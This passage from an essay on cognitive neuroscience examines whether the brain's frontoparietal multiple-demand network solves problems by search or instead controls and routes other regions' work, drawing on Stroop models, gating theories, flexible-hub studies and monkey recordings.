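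Healthy people show the same failure when a task is new and complicated. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, 88 adults learned two tasks with five rules each, and had to answer questions about all of a task's rules correctly before starting it. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. This happened in 28 per cent of cases, and in 65 per cent of those the person could still describe the rule at the end of the task.

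Performance on these tasks correlated with Culture Fair scores at 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four traditional memory tests. The correlation stayed at 0.57 when the researchers left out the rules that people couldn't describe afterwards, so forgetting the rules doesn't explain it. That is a strong correlation for a task with almost no search. But correcting for measurement error raises it only to 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in fluid intelligence unexplained. The difference from the best traditional test, memory for a sequence of locations, was also too small to be statistically reliable.

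Duncan and colleagues (2008) found that irrelevant rules cause errors. In their account, people have to turn instructions into a control program that separates the rules and specifies when each one applies. The more rules there are, the harder the program is to build, and some rules end up having no effect on behaviour. Bhandari and Duncan (2013) also studied how task complexity leads people with low fluid intelligence to neglect rules.

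The brain-imaging experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* used an even simpler task. Before each run, 36 adults memorised two or four pairs, each made up of a geometric figure and a picture. One of the figures then appeared as a cue, and for about half a minute the person watched a stream of pictures, one per second, and pressed a key whenever the picture paired with that figure came up. Only one pair mattered at a time. The extra pairs in the four-pair runs appeared only in short periods that the researchers left out of the main analysis, so that analysis compared people doing the same task in both kinds of run.

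People in the lower-scoring group, with a mean IQ of 95, missed more targets when they had memorised four pairs. The higher-scoring group, with a mean IQ of 122, was less affected. MD activity was likewise weaker in the four-pair runs, especially in the lower-scoring group, both when the target appeared and when the picture from the other main pair appeared as a lure. This is the reverse of the usual finding that MD activity rises with difficulty. The researchers suggest that the weak response reflects poor focus, with the important pictures standing out less from the rest. A search account does little to explain this result, since people already knew which picture they were looking for.

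The result does not fully fit the episode account either. If MD cortex assembles a new episode when the cue appears, memorising more pairs should affect its response to the cue. The researchers found no such effect, and activity differed only later, at the targets and lures. Error rates were also low, between 1 and 4 per cent, and a whole-brain search found no effect that survived correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore links the network to focusing on the current rule, but provides no direct evidence that the network assembles the episode at the start.

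### A model of the task

Duncan's group has recently described the network's role more broadly. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, propose that MD regions encode a mental model of the critical events in a task, "bound together in the roles and relationships needed to direct action selection". Their maze experiment compared only activity levels, so the evidence for the model comes from earlier work, in which decoding and nerve-cell recordings revealed information about stimuli, rules and responses in these regions.

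During the second episode of the matrix example, the model would contain a black dot as the starting point, a white dot as the result, and the black dot in C as the thing to change. Once these three items are in the right roles, the answer (a white dot) follows almost at once, so the region that binds them together may well be the one that produces it. That is hard to describe as control alone, because on the control-and-routing reading another region computes the answer.

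The model isn't a search either, because it has one set of contents in one arrangement, and the proposal doesn't require MD cortex to generate and compare several answers. MD cortex could therefore solve each small step without searching for the solution. The proposal would be closer to the problem-solving reading if people could also use the model to simulate an action and evaluate the result before they act. Mione and colleagues' wording allows for this but doesn't require it.

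The existing decoding results are stronger evidence that a region carries information than that it binds the pieces together. A region might represent "black", "white" and "change" without representing which colour comes first. To show binding, researchers would need to find different activity for "black becomes white" and "white becomes black", which contain the same elements. Duncan and colleagues cite recordings of electrical activity as evidence that the brain binds operations to their contents, but the task model requires many more kinds of binding.

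### Where the subproblems come from

The episode account also has to explain how the brain finds useful subproblems. In his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Duncan says that the core function of MD cortex is to take a complex problem and find the simple parts within it. Finding those parts may require search. In the CAT to DOG puzzle, "change the vowel first" is a useful subproblem, but the solver found it only after trying and failing to change the first letter. The General Problem Solver creates its subgoals in much the same way. If MD cortex chooses subproblems by considering where each one might lead, then it searches at the level of the plan, even if each episode is simple.

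Even a small matrix can offer many ways to divide the work. Suppose each cell contains three shapes, and their positions don't show which shape in one cell corresponds to which in another. There are six ways to match the shapes in cell A with those in cell B, and six ways to match them with those in cell C, which makes 36 combinations. Most of these won't produce a simple rule, so a solver may have to try several.

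The brain doesn't always have to compare the options, however. A controller could follow a fixed rule, such as starting with the most noticeable feature, working from left to right or reusing a division that helped with an earlier problem. The matrix experiments also suggest that choosing the parts isn't the only difficulty, because people who had already learned to take one feature at a time still made errors on the combined items. This is good evidence that keeping to a division is hard, but it is much less informative about how people find one in a new problem without guidance.

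In goal management training, people with head injuries practise pausing, reminding themselves of the current subgoal and working out which part of the task to do first. Duncan told Cashin-Garbutt that there is evidence that it helps in several conditions, but that it comes nowhere near restoring people's earlier abilities. The training teaches people both to choose a part and to stay with it, so we can't tell from its modest benefit which of the two they find harder.

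## Guided activation: prefrontal cortex as a source of bias

In the matrix example, the solver attends to the dot and ignores the shape and the tail. If MD cortex organises that step, it needs a way to make visual regions favour the dot. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) proposed a mechanism called guided activation. In this theory, prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, holds the current goal and rules as a pattern of sustained activity. This pattern sends extra excitation, or bias, to other parts of the brain, where pathways from stimuli to responses compete. The bias helps the pathway that suits the task to win.

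Miller and Cohen illustrate this with a pedestrian who is used to looking left before crossing a road and is now in England, where traffic comes from the right. The pathway from "kerb" to "look left" is strong from years of use. Reminders of being in England activate a prefrontal pattern that supports the weaker pathway to "look right". If that activity lapses, the pedestrian looks left again. After enough crossings, the connections along the "look right" pathway strengthen, and looking right becomes a habit that doesn't need prefrontal support.

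The theory covers all of prefrontal cortex, including areas outside the MD network, but barely addresses the parietal MD areas. Its claims about lateral prefrontal cortex are the most relevant here.

### The Stroop model

The simplest worked example of the theory is an older neural network model of the Stroop task, from Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (1990). People take about 100 milliseconds longer to name the ink colour when the word names a different colour, as when GREEN appears in red ink. A matching word speeds them up by 20 to 50 milliseconds. The ink colour has almost no effect on how quickly they read the word.

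The network has one pathway for ink colours and one for words. Each runs from input units through intermediate units to a shared pair of output units, for the responses "red" and "green". Two task units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, each connect to the intermediate units of their own pathway. The researchers trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, because people get far more practice at reading. This made the word pathway stronger, and the connection from a word input to its intermediate unit reached a strength of 2.63, against 2.20 for a colour.

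Every intermediate unit also has a resting bias of −4, which keeps it nearly silent. Switching on a task unit adds enough input to cancel that bias in one pathway. Leaving out random noise, the activity of an intermediate unit settles at:

net input = input from the stimulus − 4 + input from the task unit (4 if its task is on, otherwise 0)

activity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−net input))

If the stimulus is the word GREEN in red ink, the units for red ink and for the word GREEN reach these levels:

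| Task unit switched on | Red ink unit | Word GREEN unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Name the colour | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Read the word | 0.14 | 0.93 |

With neither task on, the network responds "green" because the word's pathway is stronger at both stages, including the connections to the output units. People likewise tend to read a word when nobody has told them what to do. With the colour task on, the red ink unit rises to 0.90 and the response is "red". The word unit stays at 0.20, and its support for "green" slows the correct response, which is the Stroop effect. When the task is reading, the ink colour has less influence because its pathway is weaker.

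The task unit adds the same amount to the intermediate units for red and green ink, so it carries no information about which colour is present. By itself, it raises the activity of both units from about 0.02 to 0.50, where the activity curve is steepest. Red ink then raises the red unit's activity by 0.40, whereas the same input would raise it by only 0.12 without the task unit. The colour pathway alone therefore maps the ink to its name, and the task unit determines how strongly that pathway responds.

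The need for control seems to depend on the relative strength of the competing pathways. If the Stroop effect arose only because reading is faster and the word reaches the response stage first, colours shown early enough should interfere with reading. In an experiment that Cohen and colleagues cite, they did not, even when they appeared 400 milliseconds before the word. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. After one day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not interfere with naming the ink. After 20 days, the interference had reversed. Colour naming thus behaved like an automatic process when the other task was new and like an effortful one once that task was well practised. This dependence on relative strength would be a reason for new tasks to demand more prefrontal activity even when they involve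 no search.

The model's quantitative fit is less impressive than the general pattern, because the researchers set the strength of the task input by hand, adjusted the resting bias between −4.0 and −4.9 to suit different experiments, and used regression to convert processing cycles into milliseconds. The task is also very easy, since the network already has a pathway from every stimulus to the right response and only has to favour one of two pathways. A matrix problem, by contrast, may require a relation that the solver has never applied to such figures. The model shows that bias is enough to select a known answer, but not whether it is enough to find an unknown one.

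### Representing a rule and carrying out a task

Miller and Cohen call the role of prefrontal cortex "modulatory rather than transmissive". They compare the brain to a railway, in which prefrontal cortex sets the switches and the trains run on tracks elsewhere. This fits how frontal damage often affects patients, who can still perform each part of an activity but put the parts together badly. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream. The theory also predicts that posterior regions should often be active without prefrontal cortex, as when people read a word, but that prefrontal cortex should much more rarely be active without them.

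Recordings from monkeys are harder to reconcile with a strict division of labour. Wael Asaad and others trained monkeys to look left after seeing one object and right after seeing another, and then changed the pairings. Relatively few cells in lateral prefrontal cortex responded to the object alone or to the direction of the eye movement alone. The largest group, 44 per cent of the cells, responded to particular combinations, such as object A when it meant "look left". In a later experiment, monkeys alternated between three rules, and more than half of the cells responded differently depending on the rule.

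Miller and Cohen take such results as evidence that prefrontal cortex represents the mappings a task requires, while other regions carry them out. But a cell that responds only when object A means "look left" already contains the answer, unlike the task unit in the Stroop model, whose activity is the same for every colour. If cells like this drive the motor system, prefrontal cortex has done the small computation itself. The recordings show that the combination of object and response is present, but they can't show whether it biases another pathway or produces the response directly.

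Human scans look more like the Stroop model. Shashidhara and colleagues found that activity patterns in MD regions differ strongly between tasks and less between types of picture. They also tested whether the pattern for a given task and picture was more than the sum of a task pattern and a picture pattern, as it would be if many cells responded to specific combinations. The sum explained most of the pattern in every part of the brain, and combinations added only a little. But fMRI pools so many cells that cells like Asaad's could be common in human MD cortex and still have little effect on the scans.

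Guided activation may also explain why the rule codes in the study by Jackson and colleagues differed between sights and sounds. In the study, 32 people judged which of four lines was the shortest or which of four tones was the highest, and one of two rules determined which button stood for each position in the sequence. The rules were identical for lines and tones, and the two sets of codes drew on overlapping voxels. A source of bias has to support a different pathway for each sense, so separate codes would be useful. A general problem solver would benefit more from a shared code, because it could then apply what it learned about a rule in one sense to the other. However, it could also work with separate codes, so the result is only modest evidence for the bias account.

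### Evidence that the bias reaches other regions

The prefrontal pattern has to be in place before the stimulus arrives if it is to bias a task. Angus MacDonald and others tested this in 2000 with a version of the Stroop task in which a cue told people, several seconds before each word appeared, whether to read the word or name its colour. During the wait, activity in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose more for colour naming, which needs more support because it competes with the habit of reading, than for reading. This is hard to explain with an account based on search, because people had only an instruction to hold and nothing yet to search.

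The pattern also has to persist through interruptions. In a memory task that Miller and Cohen describe, monkeys saw a sample picture, then a series of others, and had to respond when the sample reappeared. Cells in prefrontal cortex kept responding to the sample while the other pictures were shown. Cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual region that represents objects, did not, yet cells in both regions responded more strongly when the sample returned. The visual cells' stronger response may therefore have depended on the sustained response of the prefrontal cells.

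An intervention can show more directly that the influence runs from prefrontal cortex to visual cortex. In 1999 Hyoe Tomita and others trained monkeys to see one picture and recall the picture paired with it. They then cut the fibres that join the visual cortices of the two hemispheres, left the fibres between the frontal lobes intact, and showed the first picture to one hemisphere only. After a delay, cells in the inferior temporal cortex of the other hemisphere still represented the recalled picture. When the researchers cut the frontal fibres as well, this activity disappeared and the monkeys could no longer do the task. The signal must therefore have passed through prefrontal cortex to reach the visual region.

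That is strong evidence for top-down influence, but the signal that crossed between the frontal lobes identified one particular picture, so prefrontal cortex was passing on content as well as favouring one pathway over another. Miller and Cohen can describe the signal as a retrieval cue, which they count as a kind of bias. But if a bias can be specific enough to pick out a single memory, it becomes hard to distinguish guiding a computation from supplying its result.

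Jade Jackson and others (2021) studied the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in people by combining fMRI with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disturbs a brain region with magnetic pulses through the skull. According to Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026), in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, the experiment showed that this region has a causal role in making task-relevant information dominate, by strengthening it. This matches the Stroop model, where the task unit excites the relevant pathway and the irrelevant one loses the competition. However, the finding shows only that one part of the MD network affects what the other parts represent, not that the network biases specialist regions.

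### The order in which regions carry a rule

Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also studied visual regions. Participants pressed one of four buttons depending on where a shape appeared, and the colour of a central square showed which of two rules linked positions to buttons. The researchers scanned 30 people with fMRI and compared them with a separate group who had done the same task during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of active nerve cells. MEG tracks activity by the millisecond but locates its source poorly.

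To combine the fMRI and MEG data, the researchers measured how easily a classifier could distinguish each pair of conditions, once for every brain region in the fMRI data and once for every moment in the MEG data. They then looked for moments when the two sets of differences resembled each other and also matched the difference between the rules. They did the same for the shape's position and for the response.

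Information about which side of the screen the shape was on peaked in early visual cortex 645 milliseconds after the shape appeared, and later, between 785 and 880 milliseconds, in the MD regions that carried it. Rule information peaked first in MD regions, between 385 and 285 milliseconds before the button press, and then in early visual cortex, 130 milliseconds before the press. We would expect this order if visual cortex sends information about the stimulus forward and MD cortex sends information about the rule back. The researchers say only that the late appearance of the rule in visual cortex is consistent with feedback.

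Their caution is justified, because a signal can appear in one region and later in another without travelling from the first to the second. A third region, such as the thalamus, could send the rule to both, reaching visual cortex later. A weak signal also takes longer to detect than a strong one, so the rule might have reached visual cortex well before its measured peak there.

The method also has problems. Each peak is a single value taken from group averages, with no measure of its uncertainty. Each comparison between fMRI and MEG uses only the six differences among four conditions, and two regions with similar differences will receive similar timings whatever their real order. Rule information also seemed to be present in MD regions 2.5 seconds before the response. People in the fMRI scanner took 1.7 seconds on average to respond, so on a typical trial this was before the cue appeared.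 The MEG group may have been slower, but it is safer to rely on the peaks than on the starting points.

Timing is still useful evidence because it could have contradicted the theory. If the rule had clearly appeared in visual cortex before MD cortex, MD cortex could hardly have been its source. To establish the direction of influence, researchers would have to disturb the MD regions just before the rule normally appears in visual cortex and check whether it still appears there.

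### What chooses the bias

In the Stroop model, the experimenter switches on the task unit. Cohen and colleagues assume that some other module interprets the instructions, but they don't explain how it decides where attention should go. If that module has to understand the problem and work out which pathway will solve it, then the model leaves out the difficult part of the work. Philosophers and psychologists call this the homunculus problem, after the little person inside the head who would have to do the thinking.

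The brain may be able to adjust control without understanding the problem. When the outputs for "red" and "green" are both active, they conflict, and a simple circuit could detect this and increase the bias. In the Stroop experiment by MacDonald and others, the anterior cingulate responded more to conflicting words than to matching ones, while dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not. Miller and Cohen suggest that the cingulate detects conflict and prefrontal cortex responds by increasing control. Conflict shows that the current task needs more support, but it doesn't show which task a person should be doing.

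One reply to the wider problem is that the brain uses reward to learn when to change the contents of prefrontal cortex. Miller and Cohen describe a gate that normally stays closed, so that distractions can't displace the current goal. It opens when cells in the midbrain release a burst of dopamine, which they do in response to unexpected signs of reward, such as a banknote on the pavement. The same burst strengthens the connections that were active at the time, so if opening the gate leads to success, it becomes more likely to open in similar circumstances. The right goal therefore doesn't have to be specified in advance anywhere in the system.

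A single gate has trouble with subgoals. For example, a chess player has to replace the next move while keeping the strategy. Miller and Cohen left this problem open but pointed to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, as a likely part of the solution. In 2006 Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank developed that idea in *Making Working Memory Work*. In their model, the basal ganglia control many separate gates, each for a different part of prefrontal cortex, and learn from dopamine signals which to open. O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task with a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the target was an A followed by an X; if it was 2, a B followed by a Y. The model learned to keep the digit in one part of prefrontal cortex while it replaced the letters in another.

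Learned gating removes the homunculus for familiar situations. Once the model has learned the task, it opens a gate because opening it was rewarded before, without comparing the consequences of opening each one. This is control without the kind of search the General Problem Solver performs. The trial and error happened during learning, in real attempts instead of imagined ones. This makes the model weak as an account of fluid intelligence, because people can do the digit and letter task as soon as someone explains it, whereas the model needs many rewarded trials. Miller and Cohen raise a similar concern with the instruction to wink whenever someone says "bumblydoodle", since prefrontal cortex is unlikely to have a stored pattern for every such request. One proposed solution is flexible hubs, which would reuse parts of old rules in new tasks.

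Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen took a different approach in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). They treat control as something with benefits and costs. A control signal specifies which task to support and how strongly, and its expected value in a given state is:

expected value of control = sum, over the possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the signal and the state × value of the outcome) − cost of the signal

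The best signal is the one with the highest expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person earns a reward for naming the ink colour correctly and can exert one of three levels of control:

| Control | Chance of being correct | Cost | Expected value, reward of 10 | Expected value, reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 1 | 8.0 | 89 |
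| Strong | 0.95 | 3 | 6.5 | 92 |

For a reward of 10, moderate control is best, because the small gain in accuracy from trying harder isn't worth the extra effort, but for a reward of 100 the same gain is worth it. The theory can therefore explain why people concentrate harder when more is at stake. Conflict alone would not explain this, since the stimuli are the same.

On this account, the brain chooses among control signals. If it predicts what each signal would lead to, compares the results and keeps the best, it is carrying out a search, though over settings of attention rather than answers to the problem. In the full version of the theory, the value of an outcome includes the value of the best control signal in the state that follows, so the search also takes later steps into account. Shenhav and others assign the choice to the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate and its execution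 largely to lateral prefrontal cortex. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues count both among the MD regions, so this search would take place inside the network, while specialist regions still produced the answers.

The formula describes which signal is worth choosing, but the brain could make the same choice without comparing the options. It might instead learn over many trials that strong control leads to more reward in a certain kind of task, which would be close to learned gating. Whether such a controller is an optimizer depends on which of these it does. Experimenters could tell the two apart by announcing a change in the rewards, or in what each level of control achieves, and looking at the next trial. A controller that predicts outcomes can adjust at once, but one that relies on past rewards needs new experience first.

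## Flexible hubs and the reuse of rules in new tasks

Flexible hub theory is meant to explain how people follow an instruction the first time they hear it, which learned gating can't explain. *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (Cole, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) built the theory on guided activation, and extended that account from lateral prefrontal cortex to the whole frontoparietal control network and from familiar tasks to new ones. A hub is a region connected to many separate brain networks. A flexible hub also changes its pattern of coupling with those networks when the task changes.

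According to the theory, frontoparietal regions vary their coupling with regions across the whole brain, and do so more than other regions do. It also holds that the coupling patterns consist of reusable parts that correspond to rules, so a new task needs only a new combination of familiar parts. In the WashU news release *Brain's flexible hub network helps humans adapt*, Michael Cole compares the hubs to a large internet router, which closely matches the view that the network controls and routes the work of other regions.

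### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

Testing the theory requires many tasks that differ in their rules and in little else. Cole and colleagues made them by combining one rule of each of three types:

| Type of rule | What it specifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | The property to judge in each of two words | "Is it sweet?", "Is it green?" |
| Logical | How to combine the two answers | The answers are the same; only one answer is yes |
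| Motor | The finger to press if the combination is true | Left index, right middle |

With four rules of each type, there are 64 possible tasks (4 × 4 × 4). Fifteen people practised four of these tasks, which together used every rule exactly once, for two hours. In the scanner, half of the short blocks used the practised tasks and half used the other 60. Each of those 60 appeared in only one block of three trials. People were more than 90 per cent accurate on both the practised and the new tasks.

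### How much the coupling changes

Coupling, or functional connectivity, is the degree to which the signals of two regions rise and fall together. The researchers estimated it for every pair of 264 regions in each of the 64 tasks, and summarised each region's flexibility with a global variability coefficient:

variability of a connection = standard deviation of its strength across the 64 tasks

global variability coefficient of a region = mean variability of its 263 connections

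The average coefficient was 0.40 in the frontoparietal network and 0.36 across the whole brain. The difference was small but very consistent across people, and the frontoparietal network scored higher than each of the other nine networks. It was also the only network whose coupling with every other network varied more than the baseline.

Some of this variability must be noise, since each estimate for a new task came from a single short block. To check whether the changes were systematic, Cole and colleagues compared the tasks. Tasks that shared more rules produced more similar frontoparietal coupling patterns, and the relationship was significant at four of the five thresholds used to select the most variable connections.

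The frontoparietal network doesn't seem to always be the most flexible one. *The fronto‐parietal network is not a flexible hub during naturalistic cognition* (2021) reports no sign of unusual flexibility in the network when people took in naturalistic material instead of following task rules. The coupling of the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention to things in the environment, varied more. This limits the theory's scope but doesn't refute claims about instructed tasks. Cocuzza, Ito and colleagues (2020) also refined the theory in *Flexible Coordinator and Switcher Hubs for Adaptive Task Control*, distinguishing frontoparietal "coordinators" from "switchers" in the cingulo-opercular network.

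### What reuse predicts for an unpractised task

Suppose someone has practised a task in which they press with the left index finger if the answer to "Is it sweet?" is the same for two words, and with the left middle finger if the answers differ. They use the index finger for *grape* and *apple*, which are both sweet, and the middle finger for *leaf* and *candy*, because only candy is sweet.

In a new task, the person then judges whether the answer to "Is it green?" is the same for both words, and presses with the right index finger for yes. This task shares the logical rule "same" with the earlier one. If the brain reuses rules, the pattern for "same" should reappear in the new task, along with the patterns for "green" and "right index" that the person learned in other practised tasks. If the brain instead uses a conjunctive code, each task has its own pattern, and "same" looks different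 in every combination. Many of the monkey cells in Asaad's study responded only to particular pairings of object and movement, which is closer to a conjunctive code.

Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, tested the prediction with activity patterns in lateral prefrontal cortex. They trained classifiers to identify the logical rule in the practised tasks, then applied them successfully to the new ones. This is a demanding test because each logical rule always occurred with the same sensory and motor rules during practice, so a classifier could have learned to recognise a sensory rule such as "sweet" instead. Such a classifier would have identified the right logical rule in only 12 of the 60 new tasks (20 per cent), below the chance level of 25 per cent.

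The 2013 study did something similar with coupling. The researchers trained classifiers on the new tasks and tested them on the practised ones:

| Rule to identify | Accuracy | Chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 33.3% | 25% | 0.040 |
| Sensory | 31.7% | 25% | 0.077 |
| Motor | 40.0% | 25% | 0.003 |
| All three (the exact task) | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.013 |

The sensory result falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The classifiers had 60 cases, four practised tasks for each of 15 people, so 5 per cent accuracy means they identified the exact task three times, where chance predicts about once. Cole and colleagues argue that the hypothesis depends on whether the information is present at all, rather than on high accuracy. That is fair, but a result this weak needs support from other data. The 2011 study can't provide much, because both papers analyse the same experiment.

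*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the 64 tasks with coloured bars and tones instead of words. People were 87.7 per cent accurate on the practised tasks, 84.9 per cent on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised one, and 83.5 per cent on those that shared one. Reusing rules seems to help, but the differences are small, and the participants, who had a lifetime of experience, hardly needed the practice.

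The researchers also measured whether a change of rule has the same effect on brain activity in different tasks. Take a task with the rules "both", "red" and "left index", and subtract its activity pattern from that of the same task with "either" in place of "both". The result is a vector, a list of the changes across all the voxels in a region. Now do the same for a pair of tasks that use "vertical" instead of "red". If the two vectors are parallel, adding the first change to the activity for "both" and "vertical" predicts the activity for "either" and "vertical", even in someone who has never done that task. The parallelism score is the average similarity of all such vectors:

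parallelism score = mean cosine of the angle between the change vectors, over all pairs of contexts

A score of 1 means that the change has the same direction everywhere, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Logical rules had significant scores mainly in frontoparietal areas (0.22 on average), sensory rules in higher visual areas and the dorsal attention network (0.15), and motor rules in the cortex that controls movement and touch (0.29). These scores are well below 1, partly because of noise in the scans. The codes may also depend on the context, as in the differences between sights and sounds that Jackson and colleagues found.

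The distribution of the scores fits a division of labour in which frontoparietal cortex handles the abstract part of the task and other regions handle the rest. But the logical rules are also the ones that no region obviously specialises in. Motor cortex can move a finger and visual cortex can judge whether a bar is red, but some region has to determine whether two such judgements are the same. If frontoparietal cortex makes that comparison, it is computing part of the solution, although applying a given rule to two judgements does not require a search.

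### Shared components in monkeys

Recordings from nerve cells show more directly how one task might borrow from another. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks with the same stimuli, which varied in shape and colour:

| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks to answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
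| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the judgment from C2 with the responses from S1. A classifier trained to read colour from lateral prefrontal activity during C2 could also read it during C1, although the two tasks require different eye movements. A classifier trained to read the responses in S1 also worked in C1. In this sense the tasks share subspaces, which are sets of activity patterns across many cells that carry one kind of information.

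During C1, colour information appeared in the shared colour subspace about 63 milliseconds before movement information appeared in the shared response subspace. On individual trials, stronger colour information predicted stronger movement information. In C2, the same colour information instead predicted movements along the other diagonal.

The monkeys were not told when the task changed, so they had to infer it from rewards. Tafazoli and colleagues measured the monkeys' belief about the task from neural activity before each stimulus appeared. In blocks where the monkeys had last used these two targets for shape, the colour signal grew and the shape signal faded as they discovered that colour now mattered. The colour signal was also stronger when the earlier activity indicated a firmer belief in C1. Guided activation predicts this kind of selective strengthening.

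However, the prefrontal cortex may do more than control and route the work of other regions. The same population of its cells carried the task, the colour category and the response, as we would expect if it converted the category into the response. The conversion could still happen elsewhere, with prefrontal cells reflecting its result. Colour codes generalised less well between tasks in the other regions, but the samples there were smaller, with 64 cells in parietal cortex compared with 480 in lateral prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had also trained for months, so the experiment shows reuse among familiar tasks but doesn't test whether reuse speeds up the learning of new ones.

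### Coupling when a decision needs more information

If frontoparietal hubs collect information for a decision, their coupling should also change between trials of a single task, depending on how much is still uncertain. Leach, Stokes and colleagues (2026), in *Frontoparietal Hub Connectivity Integrates Information from Multiple Sources*, analysed scans of 38 people who had to combine something they saw with something they remembered. In each trial, people judged whether a cloud of dots contained more red or yellow, then saw a face overlaid on a scene. Under one hidden mapping, red meant "judge the face" and yellow meant "judge the scene", and the other mapping reversed this. The mapping switched without warning every 10 to 20 trials, so people had to infer the current one from feedback.

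The researchers modelled the decision as a combination of probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is 80 per cent sure the dots are mostly red and 90 per cent sure that red currently means "face". If the two beliefs are independent, the four possibilities are:

| | Red means face (0.9) | Red means scene (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly red (0.8) | 0.72, judge the face | 0.08, judge the scene |
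| Mostly yellow (0.2) | 0.18, judge the scene | 0.02, judge the face |

The probability that the face task is correct is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The model also calculates entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the four cells. Here the entropy is about 1.2 bits, out of a maximum of 2. If the person had no idea which colour was more common, it would rise to about 1.5 bits, and the two tasks would be equally likely.

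To test whether uncertainty changes coupling, Leach and colleagues fitted an equation to the trial-by-trial activity of each pair of regions:

activity in region T = b0 + b1 × activity in region S + b2 × (activity in region S × entropy) + b3 × entropy

The important term is b2. If it is positive, the activity of the two regions is more closely related on uncertain trials. The b3 term accounts for the possibility that uncertainty simply makes region T more active.

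While the dots were the current evidence, higher entropy increased the coupling of frontoparietal hubs with many parts of the brain, and more so with regions that carried information about the colour, the mapping or the task. After feedback, larger errors in the person's inferred task went with weaker coupling to motor cortex and stronger coupling to regions that carried the colour and the mapping, the sources of the belief that needed revision.

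The evidence is weaker for the moment when people chose their response, because no effect survived correction for multiple comparisons. In exploratory analyses, confidence in the face task went with stronger coupling to right motor cortex, and confidence in the scene task went with stronger coupling to left motor cortex. But everyone used the left hand for faces and the right hand for scenes, and each hand is controlled by the motor cortex on the opposite side. Because the researchers never swapped the hands, it is unclear whether this pattern reflects choosing a task or preparing to move a hand.

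### Whether changing coupling means routing

Two regions can have correlated activity without communicating. If they respond separately to the same stimulus, their signals will be correlated because the blood response has a similar shape in both. The models used in the 2013 study and by Leach and colleagues included average task responses to reduce this problem, but Cole and colleagues acknowledge that this may not remove it entirely. A shared influence, such as a change in alertness on uncertain trials, could also make the activity of two regions vary together.

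Correlations between regions also don't always rise when the regions do more work. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* (2020) compared seven tasks with rest and found that the average correlation between regions was lower in all seven. In four of them, correlations were lower in the regions whose activity changed most. A region could therefore be routing work while its measured correlation with other regions falls.

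Even perfect measurements of communication would not solve the problem that Thiele's results raised, which is that a region that solves problems itself also needs wide connections. It would need input from different regions to judge sweetness and greenness, and would send its answers to a different part of motor cortex for each finger. Its coupling would therefore change with every rule, and tasks that share a rule would produce similar patterns. Leach's results fit this description too, since a region that solves problems should couple more strongly with the regions that inform it when the answer is uncertain. Flexible coupling is therefore weak evidence about whether the frontoparietal network routes or computes, although it is strong evidence against the network working in isolation, which hardly anyone proposes.

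Knowing the direction of influence would help, but Leach and colleagues state that their method can't establish it. Nee (2021), in *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control*, estimated directed influences in two groups, of 24 and 25 people. Nee found that areas in the middle of the frontoparietal network excite areas at all levels of it, while areas at either end excite those at their own level and suppress the others. But these are influences within the network, so they don't show how it affects specialist regions.

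A better test would be what information the hub represents. A pure router could let colour information reach motor cortex while representing only the rule, whereas a region that solves the problem has to represent the colour, the intermediate answers and the response. By that test, the monkey recordings suggest that prefrontal cortex does at least some of the computation. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* (2025), a human study of language, points the other way. In it, people applied learned rules to words with invented endings, such as "short-kla". Frontoparietal cortex was involved in applying the rules, but the new meanings were represented in language-related areas of the left hemisphere. This separation is less certain because one of those areas is in the left inferior frontal lobe, where language and MD regions are next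 to each other.

### What rule reuse leaves to search

Rule reuse explains how someone can do a new task correctly on the first attempt without searching for a solution. The instructions combine three familiar rules, and the brain reinstates the stored pattern for each, so twelve patterns are enough for 64 tasks. This weakens one argument that the MD network solves problems itself, because its strong activity in a new task may come from assembling known rules.

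In a matrix problem, however, people have to find the rules themselves. Suppose a person had to discover which of the 64 tasks they were meant to do. They might have to try all 64 if each task were a separate item, but would have at most 12 rules to try if feedback let them test each type of rule separately. Reusing rules makes the search much smaller, though something still has to propose a rule and reject it when it fails.

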